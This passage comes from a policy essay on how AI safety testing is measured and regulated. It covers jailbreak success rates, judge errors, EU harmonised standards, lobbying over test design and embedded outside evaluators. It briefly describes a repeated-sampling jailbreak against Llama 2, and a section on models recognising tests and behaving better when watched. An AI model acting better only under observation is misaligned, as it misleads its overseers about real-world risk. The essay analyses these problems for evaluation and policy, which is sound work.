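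The Microsoft team then tried an attack that required almost no skill, asking Meta's Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful questions 50 times each, with the model set to give highly varied answers. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the questions. In an earlier study, the best specialised attack on the same model had a success rate of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but much of the apparent power of clever attacks may come from repetition.

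The right number of attempts depends on the danger. Somebody who receives bad medical advice probably asked once, while somebody who wants to build a weapon can keep trying, though the company may notice the repeated attempts. The Chinese standard requires services to announce that they will take measures, such as suspension, against users who repeatedly enter illegal requests. Its 90% test applies to the model's raw output, so it doesn't measure how well these measures work.

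The choice of goals matters as much. The 160 questions came from an earlier study and were all meant to break AI companies' rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten questions about political activities and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy. They judged seven borderline and two clearly harmless. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models, but some of those successes were helpful answers to harmless questions.

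Somebody also has to decide whether each attack worked, and this judge is often another AI model. If α is the true success rate, the reported rate will on average be

reported rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − α)

Suppose half of the attacks on each of two models, A and B, really succeed, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured success rates can still be 46% for A and 60% for B. This happens if the judge counts 76% of the real successes and 16% of the failures as successes for A, but 90% and 30% for B. Something similar has happened in practice. One research team found that its judges often misclassified a safe kind of answer from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models.

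False alarms matter most when a model is fairly safe. If 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge catches 90% of them but also counts 5% of the failed attacks as successes, the reported success rate will be about 5.9%, and roughly 85% of the reported successes will be false. Many judges score each answer, and the tester chooses the threshold above which an answer counts as harmful. Raising the threshold removes some false alarms but also misses more real successes, so a company can lower its published rate without changing the model.

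Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that an attack success rate describes only one session and may not be reproducible. They suggest averaging over repeated runs. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation, but it doesn't correct for a biased judge or a badly chosen set of goals.

### Whether anyone checks the judges

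In 2024 Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed company practice and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* They found that activities called red teaming differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what the testers attacked, what resources they had and what anyone did with the results. They concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre, meaning a measure that makes people feel safer without making them safer. They also accepted that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, so their criticism applies mainly to what companies and governments claim for it.

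Since then, researchers have looked more closely at whether the people and models that rate AI behaviour agree. High agreement can be misleading when harmful answers are rare. If two raters each mark 5% of answers as harmful at random, they will agree on about 90% of them. Statisticians therefore use measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance, and these would be close to zero here.

*Measurement Without Validity* surveys 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and finds that 26 report no such measure. It estimates that about 80% of the papers lacked a measure that suited their design, though the survey's four raters, one person and three AI models, gave figures ranging from 61% to 84%. The papers were not a random sample, and most were not specifically about red teaming. But red teamers have the same problem when they ask a model or a crowd to decide what counts as harmful.

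A check on a test's validity can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Li and colleagues edited questions from five safety benchmarks to see whether two models' scores changed only when the meaning did. For two of the benchmarks, one kind of layout change never reached the program that scored the models, so it could not have affected the scores. A reader would have seen stable results and assumed that the benchmark was reliable. The researchers introduced another error while fixing the first. A single case study with two small models can't show how common such errors are, but a regulator who reads only the final numbers would be unlikely to spot them.

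### Models that recognise a test

AI developers have to allow for the possibility that a model behaves better when its input looks like a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

If models behave better when they suspect a test, it is hard to tell whether a new model has improved. Suppose a model attacks other people's computers in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test half the time, testers will measure an attack rate of 10%. If its successor suspects a test 90% of the time and is otherwise identical, they will measure 2%. The company could report a fivefold improvement although nothing had changed in real use.

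Testers can look separately at the runs in which the model doesn't mention being tested, but a model might suspect a test without saying so. They can also make tests look more like ordinary use. OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations, described earlier, should help with this for chatbots, but a realistic copy of a company's network or a software project is harder to build.

California's incident reports could reveal some deceptive behaviour that red teaming may have missed. The law counts certain kinds of deception by a model as incidents, unless they occur during a test designed to provoke them. The developer would have to notice the deception before reporting it.

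### Faults that get fixed

Defenders of red teaming can accept nearly all of these criticisms, because the criticisms apply to its use as a measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt its use as an "existence proof", in which testers look for examples of bad behaviour and for problems nobody had thought of. A developer that has seen its model explain how to make a weapon knows it has something to fix, even if it doesn't know how often such attacks succeed.

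According to OpenAI's account of its external red teaming, testers found before the release of a voice version of GPT-4o that the model sometimes began to imitate the user's voice without being asked. Few people would have included this in a list of test questions written in advance. OpenAI restricted the model to a few approved voices and added a filter to detect departures from them. The examples in the account can't show how often testers miss faults, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish, but this was a real fault and users are better off without it.

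Rehse and colleagues add that red teamers can search a much wider range of inputs than a fixed set of questions, and can keep testing after release as the developer changes the model. Srivastava and colleagues cite Microsoft's experience of red teaming 100 AI products, which suggests that automation widens the search but that people still need to oversee it.

Rehse and colleagues also propose that red teams estimate how much money or skill someone needs to make a model misbehave in a particular setting. An independent organiser would pay red teamers more for new and serious faults, and other people would check whether each fault was real. If skilled testers needed two hours to break last year's model and 200 hours to break this year's, that would be more informative than a success rate from an unknown number of attempts. The estimate would still depend on who the testers were, which was Anderson's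 complaint about tiger teams in 1972. It would also go out of date as attackers got better AI tools.

Legislators who want red teaming mainly to get faults fixed could require developers to record each serious fault, what they changed, and whether the original attack still worked afterwards. Article 55 comes fairly close. It requires companies to document their adversarial testing and reduce the risks they find, but not to publish the details. California's law requires a public summary of risk assessments and their results, but the summary doesn't have to list the individual faults testers found.

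## How standards bodies fill in a test the law has left open

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. It doesn't say how a company should measure accuracy or what level is appropriate. The EU usually leaves such details to harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. These standards could determine what many of the act's tests measure. By October 2026 the bodies had finished only one, and it covers how a company manages its work rather than how to measure an AI system.

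### From a legal requirement to a cited standard

Since 1985 the EU has limited many product laws to "essential requirements" and left technical details, such as how easily a toy may burn, to standards. The European Commission described the procedure in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The European Commission starts by sending a request to one or more of three recognised standards bodies. For the AI Act it chose CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. The Commission's questions and answers list the ten areas they are to cover. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity depend most directly on measuring what a system does. The other areas include risk management, record keeping, human oversight and quality management.

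JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts join through their national standards bodies and try to reach consensus in working groups. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which outsiders can comment through the national bodies. Those bodies then normally hold a formal vote on it.

Finally, the Commission reviews the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Citation creates a presumption of conformity: authorities must treat a company that follows the standard as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that it meets those requirements. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

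The Commission's review comes closest to checking whether a test works. Under the checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC, tests should be "reproducible and appropriate", so that a company can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Reproducibility concerns reliability, but "appropriate" could cover validity, and a strict reviewer might use the word to reject a poor test. Still, the Commission's account does not require the committee to submit a validation study, such as a trial showing how many biased hiring tools a proposed bias test would catch. The reviewers mainly compare the text of the standard with that of the law, and the Commission says it has no power to interfere in the technical content if the two match.

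### What the two judgments changed

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice clarified the legal status of these standards in a case involving James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder that had bought crushed stone that damaged a building. The court ruled that the harmonised standard for such stone formed part of EU law, so it could interpret the standard even though a private body had written it. The court relied partly on the Commission's duty to keep the standards bodies' work under "detailed monitoring". It also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not oblige an Irish judge to find the stone fit for use under ordinary sales law. Meeting a cited standard therefore makes it easier to satisfy a regulator, but it doesn't settle every dispute about a product's quality.

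The Commission responded by rewriting its request template and giving its officials guidance on checking standards before citation. These changes made the legal review stricter but added no requirement for evidence about test methods.

The second case began when two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. Standards bodies normally sell these documents. In 2024 the court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people should have free access to the law. A researcher who doubts a cited test can now at least ask the Commission for the method without paying for it.

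The researcher may be unable to find out why the committee chose that method. The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that the court took no position on meeting agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission argues that these documents are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. But minutes could show that a committee had considered a better test and rejected it as too expensive. Without them, a number in a standard can be as unexplained as the payment card industry's yearly interval.

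### Two missed deadlines and a shortcut

The Commission first asked for the AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the act became law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the original deadline as April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed.

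One cause was a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an unnamed committee member in its investigation *Bias baked in* describing "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to reuse the standard for the act's quality management rules. According to the investigation, the dispute delayed the start of that work by more than a year.

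European standards bodies often adopt international standards. The Observatory cites a 2023 report in which 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions. But the Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable, because it treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. A company could have followed that standard and weighed harm to applicants against its own profits.

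Colorado's 2024 act had accepted the same standard as one of the conditions for its legal defence. The EU's slower procedure worked better here because officials compared the standard with the law's purpose before giving it legal effect. They could do that by reading both documents, but they would need data to find out whether a test of accuracy or bias works.

The drafts also had more ordinary problems. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of them and found issues with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

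CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a shorter procedure that the two organisations' boards adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and the committee would address any enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

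A small group may give outsiders less influence over the wording, but the treatment of comments seems more worrying for the quality of a test. If a statistician showed during the enquiry that a proposed bias test misses most biased systems, and the national bodies supported the draft anyway, CEN and CENELEC could publish it with the flaw and leave the correction for later. The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard, but after two missed deadlines it would have a strong reason to accept an imperfect one.

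CEN and CENELEC call the shortcut exceptional and temporary. They say they consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026 because companies would otherwise have had to comply with the act without them.

### Postponing the duty

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed the duties. It is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The rules for uses such as hiring and law enforcement now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

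The regulation's preamble lists the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and the system for assessing conformity.

The payment card industry had done the reverse, requiring penetration tests long before it published detailed guidance. Waiting spares companies from guessing what the law requires, but the people these systems assess go longer without the act's protections. The extra time also guarantees only that more standards will exist, because neither the regulation's stated reasons nor the Commission's procedure requires a study of the test methods before the rules start to apply.

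According to the preamble, the Commission should also request further documents that would combine the AI Act's requirements with those for particular products. These documents are supposed to build on the harmonised standards already cited under the AI Act, but none had been cited when the regulation appeared.

The first is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. In October, the committee was still working on all the others.

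The standard sets requirements for how a company in any sector governs, documents and maintains its AI systems. It gives companies a clear way to meet Article 17 of the act, which requires a quality management system that includes written testing procedures. CEN-CENELEC announced that the standard "changes everything", but an assessor can confirm that a company has a testing procedure and follows it without knowing whether the procedure would detect a biased hiring tool.

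The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, so no harmonised standard defined the "standardised protocols" for adversarial testing that Article 55 refers to. The Commission instead points companies to the voluntary code of practice, which doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

Since 2 December 2026, the Digital Omnibus has also banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems that could foreseeably do this and lack adequate safeguards, even if their makers never intended it. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. The preamble explicitly allows red teaming to check compliance with the ban on child abuse material, but it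 gives no test method and no figure for "sufficiently".

### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who else took part. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who appeared to be involved.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
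| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together make up 55% of the members listed. The Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that the list is incomplete, since the Commission spoke of more than 200 experts, and that it couldn't confirm every membership. It saw no reason to expect bias in who mentions the committee online, but that is hard to know, because people who sell AI advice may be more eager than civil servants to advertise their role.

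According to the Commission, however, the committee's own questionnaire from March 2025 showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts might be compatible if many consultants described themselves as independent, because the corporate share in the Observatory's count falls to 38% without consultancies. But consultants don't have to disclose publicly whom they represent, so outsiders can't tell whether this explains the difference. The Commission had earlier told the Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

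Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, because national delegations cast the votes and a multinational with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One unnamed expert told the Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries supported the same view, and all turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three delegations, although a delegation leader has to present the position agreed by the national body.

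The four EU-funded organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment have no vote, but they do have some influence. The one for small firms leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the trade unions' representative leads a group on making the process more inclusive.

The two available counts cover only whose interests members represent, not how many members know how to validate a test. Some of the academics and company engineers presumably know how, but a committee with equal numbers of companies and campaigners could still adopt a bad measurement if none of its members could spot the problem.

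The Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission was failing to make the process transparent and accountable. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to apply rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that its conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs. It also said that the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. Seven Commission officials observe the committee but don't draft anything.

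The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), finds no maladministration. She accepts that the Commission takes concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and gives the standards a "meaningful substantive review". She also encourages the Commission to push for more transparency and suggests how. But as of October, the review had led to the citation of only one AI standard, which didn't require the reviewers to judge a measurement of accuracy or bias.

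The Commission reasonably objects to banning conflicts of interest, but its objection is a much weaker argument for keeping those conflicts secret, because publishing affiliations would not require the Commission to exclude anyone.

CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has brought together the widest range of participants ever involved in European AI standardisation. They also point to the public enquiry, a newsletter and other efforts that go beyond their usual practice. Their stronger defence is the need for technical knowledge. The companies that build AI systems know a great deal about how those systems fail, and will have to run whatever tests the standards require. Even Natalia Giorgi, who represents European trade unions in this work and objects to leaving fundamental rights to private bodies, told the Observatory that laws would be more complex if legislators had to settle every technical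 detail.

The AI Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards fall short. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to do so at that stage. If it did, its officials would have as little evidence as the standards bodies about which tests work, and less help from the people who run those tests.

### Why rules about process come first

Although the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the quality management work by more than a year, that work still produced the first standard. This is only one case, but Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told the Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus more on process than on specific outcomes. He said this makes outcomes harder to enforce.

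The need for consensus is probably part of the explanation. Suppose two vendors sell tools that screen job applicants, and each tests its tool on the same 1,000 people, 100 of whom are suitable.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable people selected | 60 | 95 |
| Unsuitable people selected | 40 | 155 |
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 92% | 84% |
| Share of suitable people selected | 60% | 95% |

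One vendor will want the standard to define accuracy as the share of correct decisions, and another will want it to count how many suitable people the tool finds. Each has a reasonable argument, and each would lose customers under the other's definition. But both can agree that a company should choose a suitable measure, write down its reasons and keep the results. A committee looking for consensus can adopt that rule quickly, but it lets each vendor use a different measure, so nobody can compare the two tools.

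A process rule can cover a medical device and a hiring tool with the same words, whereas a useful accuracy threshold would have to differ between them. Committees also have decades of experience with management standards. A measurement standard needs experiments, and a committee of experts who often pay their own travel costs is badly placed to run them.

Some of the choices are political rather than technical. Earlier harmonised standards mostly dealt with product safety, which a laboratory can test, for example by setting fire to a toy and timing the flames. The AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights too, according to researchers cited by the Observatory. How much a hiring tool's results may differ between groups is a question about fairness, and engineers have no special authority to answer it. A committee that leaves out a numerical limit avoids making a political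 decision that the legislature also avoided.

The committee isn't solely to blame for this, because the AI Act itself requires a quality management system and the Commission asked for a standard on it. A process standard can still be useful. The Commission asked for the quality management standard to cover monitoring AI systems after their release. If companies shared their monitoring records, researchers could compare them with the earlier test results.

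A committee that agrees on a measurement too early can standardise a repeatable test of the wrong thing, as happened with cigarettes. A more modest standard would specify how testers report their results without declaring any score safe.

Red teaming is a good candidate for a reporting standard, because a committee could agree now on what testers must report without knowing what attack success rate is acceptable. The international bodies ISO and IEC have begun a project on red-team testing of AI, numbered 42119-7 in their series on testing AI systems. Their standard could require testers to state how many attempts they made at each goal, who chose the goals, and how often the judge that scored the attempts was wrong on a sample that people had checked. Regulators could then tell whether two companies' results were comparable. The standard would create a presumption of conformity in the EU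 only if the European standards bodies adopted it at the Commission's request and the Commission cited it.

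## Who gains from a testing duty and how they shape it

Companies that send experts to standards committees have money at stake in what a law requires, but their interests differ. A firm that sells penetration tests or bias audits gains when more organisations have to buy them. A firm that sells a product for passing the test, such as a chemical that stops foam from catching fire, gains when the test is hard to pass without that product. Companies that have to take the test usually want it to be cheap and narrow, though they may support a testing requirement if the likely alternative is a limit on what they can sell.

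A test can serve these interests and still be good. Makers of smoke alarms profit from laws that require smoke alarms, and the alarms work. To show that an interest distorted a test, we need evidence of what the firms did and evidence, which is much harder to find, that the test got worse because of it.

### The people who sell the tests

Security firms use legal duties to attract customers. For instance, Security Arsenal's page on the card industry's penetration testing requirement summarizes the rule and also serves as an advertisement. The summary can be accurate, but a security firm has little reason to add that no published study shows that requiring the test reduces breaches.

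New York's hiring law created a similar market for bias audits. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* how their audit firm, Eticas, studied other auditors' work under the law and then built software to help employers comply. They also discuss the law's weaknesses, including its metrics and its coverage of demographic groups. Holistic AI also sold audits while criticising the median rule. Both firms might earn more from fuller audits, but they see the flaws sooner than most people because they do the calculations.

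Auditors also shape the test by deciding what to do beyond the legal minimum. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), practising auditors derive audit criteria partly from the text of New York's law and partly from their own experience. They argue that mathematical measures alone can't capture the effects of biased algorithms. An employer that disagrees, or just wants to spend less, can hire an auditor who does only the required calculation.

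### How New York's hiring law became narrower

A bill before New York's city council in early 2020 would have banned the sale of hiring tools that had not had a bias audit in the past year. The audit would have assessed whether a tool was likely to comply with the city's ban on employment discrimination. The law that passed in 2021 put the duty on employers instead of sellers. It requires auditors to test only for effects by sex, race and ethnicity, the categories that large US employers already report to the federal government. The city's discrimination ban also covers age, disability and sexual orientation.

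The council may have left out disability and age for reasons other than lobbying. Few applicants tell an employer about a disability, so an auditor would have even more missing data on disability than on race. But the council could have required other kinds of evidence, such as testing whether a video interview tool works for people with speech impairments, and it didn't.

Pymetrics, a vendor whose tools assess applicants through computer games, backed the bill. It already adjusted its models to satisfy the four-fifths rule before customers used them. Researchers at Northeastern University confirmed this in an audit the company paid for, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021). A law that made every vendor's customers publish impact ratios would have suited Pymetrics better than rivals that had not done this. The company may also have believed in the measure,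 and its support doesn't show which motive mattered more.

The city's consumer agency narrowed the definition of a covered tool further when it wrote its rules. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. That could easily include a score given slightly less weight than an interview, but the agency's rules exclude such a score. A first draft of the rules also covered tools that an employer used to "modify" conclusions reached in other ways. The final version limited this to tools used to overrule such conclusions.

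*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) attributes the narrowing to industry lobbying and reports that most companies came to consider their tools exempt. It is based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. Auditors said they struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The interviewees disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and Groves and colleagues distinguish four roles played by people who call themselves auditors. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), citing Groves and colleagues, lists both problems among the obstacles that algorithm auditors often meet.

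The audited company keeps a lot of influence even after the rules are final, because the auditor often depends on it for data. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor should at minimum be able to feed inputs they choose into a system and see the outputs. An auditor with that access could submit matched applications that differ only in a detail such as the name. New York's auditors have no right to such access, so they often have to calculate ratios from whatever records the client or vendor provides.

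The claim that lobbying narrowed the definition has reasonable but limited support. Employers and software companies asked for a narrow definition in the public comments, and the agency adopted one. But the agency had no new money for the job, which gave it its own reason to prefer a law that covered fewer tools. Some of the people interviewed sold audits and would have had more customers under a broad definition. The agency also made changes that the industry had less reason to want. It dropped a proposed technical condition that would have let more software fall outside the definition of AI, and it tightened the rules on auditors' independence.

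Audit sellers seem to have gained much less than the employers. Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits, which is a small market for a city of more than eight million people.

### The furniture test that sold flame retardants

The record is much fuller for Technical Bulletin 117, a furniture rule that California introduced in 1975. It required furniture foam to pass a test in which a laboratory held a small open flame to a strip of bare foam for 12 seconds. Ordinary polyurethane foam burns easily, so manufacturers usually passed by adding flame retardants. California is such a large market that many of them sold the treated foam across the country.

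The test was flawed because it used bare foam. In a typical furniture fire, the cover fabric burns first and exposes the foam to a much larger flame than the one in the laboratory. In the 1990s, scientists at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission compared upholstered furniture containing treated and untreated foam and found no practically important difference in how well it resisted an open flame. The test could therefore sort foam samples reliably while predicting little about the safety of a sofa.

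*Halogenated Flame Retardants* (Shaw, Blum and colleagues, 2010) adds that fire deaths fell at similar rates in California and in states without such a rule. This is weaker evidence than it looks because people in other states also bought the treated furniture. Blum was also a leading campaigner against the chemicals. The burning tests are more convincing because they compare the two kinds of foam directly.

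State legislators rejected several bills between 2007 and 2011 that would have restricted flame retardants or changed the test. In the *Chicago Tribune* series *Playing with Fire* (2012), Patricia Callahan, Sam Roe and Michael Hawthorne showed how the chemical makers had fought such changes. A group called Citizens for Fire Safety presented itself as a coalition that included firefighters and doctors, but its only members were the three largest makers, Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL. A burn surgeon whom the group paid told legislators about a baby who had died in a fire because a pillow lacked flame retardants. The reporters found that no such death had occurred.

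The industry also relied on a real study from the 1980s, in which a government laboratory found that flame retardants gave people 15 times as long to escape. The lead scientist, Vytenis Babrauskas, told the *Tribune* that the companies had distorted this result, because the products in the study contained far more flame retardant than ordinary furniture. The study was evidence that heavily treated materials can slow a fire, but the companies used it to defend a test that furniture with much less flame retardant could pass.

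Cigarette companies helped too. Dropped cigarettes started many of the deadliest furniture fires, and regulators could have reduced these fires by requiring cigarettes that go out when nobody is smoking them. According to the *Tribune*, the tobacco industry cultivated a national association of fire marshals that pushed for flame-retardant furniture instead. Furniture tests cost the tobacco companies less than limits on cigarettes would have.

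Governor Jerry Brown ordered a revision in 2012, soon after the series appeared. The 2013 version uses a smouldering cigarette instead of an open flame and tests the cover fabric as well as the filling. Manufacturers have had to comply since January 2015 and can do so without flame retardants, though the rule doesn't forbid them. Chemtura sued to stop the change and lost. Furniture makers had no reason to defend the old test once they could pass the new one without buying the chemicals, and they later supported a law that made the new version the national standard in 2021.

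This is strong evidence that sellers of a product defended a poor test, but it doesn't show that they designed it. State officials may have chosen a bare-foam test in 1975 because it was cheap and easy to repeat.

### Lobbying over the EU's code for AI models

The companies subject to testing were more prominent in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code is voluntary, but it fills in much of what Article 55 leaves open about testing. Independent experts led the drafting from autumn 2024, and nearly 1,000 people took part, including academics, campaigners and company staff.

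The Commission also held separate workshops for the companies that build the models. *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, contrasts these with the large online meetings open to everyone else, where participants could do little more than submit their own questions and vote for each other's questions. The companies had many more staff than other participants to comment on drafts of a long technical document.

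Early drafts of the code listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies would have to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks to consider. The final code, published in July, names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It requires outside evaluation of a model unless the model is similarly safe to one the company has already assessed, or the company looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Each company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

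This looks like the outcome a tested company would prefer, with a duty to evaluate and no outside limit on the results. But the campaigners' evidence is mainly about who got into which meetings. The expert chairs may have moved discrimination to the optional list because nobody had a good way to test a general-purpose model for it, or because other EU laws already dealt with it. And Article 55, which was written before work on the code began, set no limit on risk.

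The companies also disagreed among themselves about the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, whose head of global affairs had called the requirements unworkable, refused to sign. Meta apparently considered the code too burdensome, even if it was a lighter substitute for real limits.

### An experiment in who pays the auditor

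In most of these cases, the company being tested chooses and pays the tester. An auditor known for finding problems may then lose business to more lenient auditors. The size of this effect is hard to measure because we rarely know what an honest auditor would have reported. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) were able to check this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

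Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state regulator. Under the rules, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers the reports were unreliable. Some said a factory could buy one for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), which was less than it cost to take the measurements.

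The researchers worked with the regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 factories to a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Other factories reported paying an average of about 24,000.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
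- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these checks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Even with a 20% chance of a check at each factory, an auditor who invented readings at ten factories would escape every check only about 11% of the time, assuming the checks are independent.

Under the old system, auditors reported a reading as legal in 29% of audits when the check showed that it wasn't. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, presumably because a factory that appeared far cleaner than its neighbours might attract attention. Under the new system, such false reports were 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better firms.

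About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new system, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. Duflo and colleagues note that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. The researchers think the changes depend on each other. A factory can still bribe auditors assigned by an authority if nobody checks their work, and even with checks, auditors gain from a reputation for leniency if the factory does the hiring. The result also comes from one industry-heavy state, Gujarat, over two years. Still, it suggests that limits on how long an auditor can serve, like the ten-year limit in the EU's Digital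 Services Act, may not achieve much by themselves, since Gujarat already had a stricter one.

New York could copy most of this by assigning bias auditors, paying them from a fee on employers, and having a second auditor recalculate a fifth of the ratios from the original data. That would catch careless or dishonest arithmetic, including the impossible ratios above 1, but not an honest auditor's misleading result, because the second auditor would use the same median. Checks worked in Gujarat because everyone agreed on how to measure the pollutants, but there is no comparable measurement for whether an AI model is likely to deceive its developer.

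### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. No law required this, although both had pledged in a voluntary White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The terms of this access matter beyond the two companies because legislators often borrow from existing practice, as Colorado did with red teaming.

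Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started to receive "employee-like access". Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

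A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project that also has limits on access.

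| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | Six people | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI approves | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
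| What the company can redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
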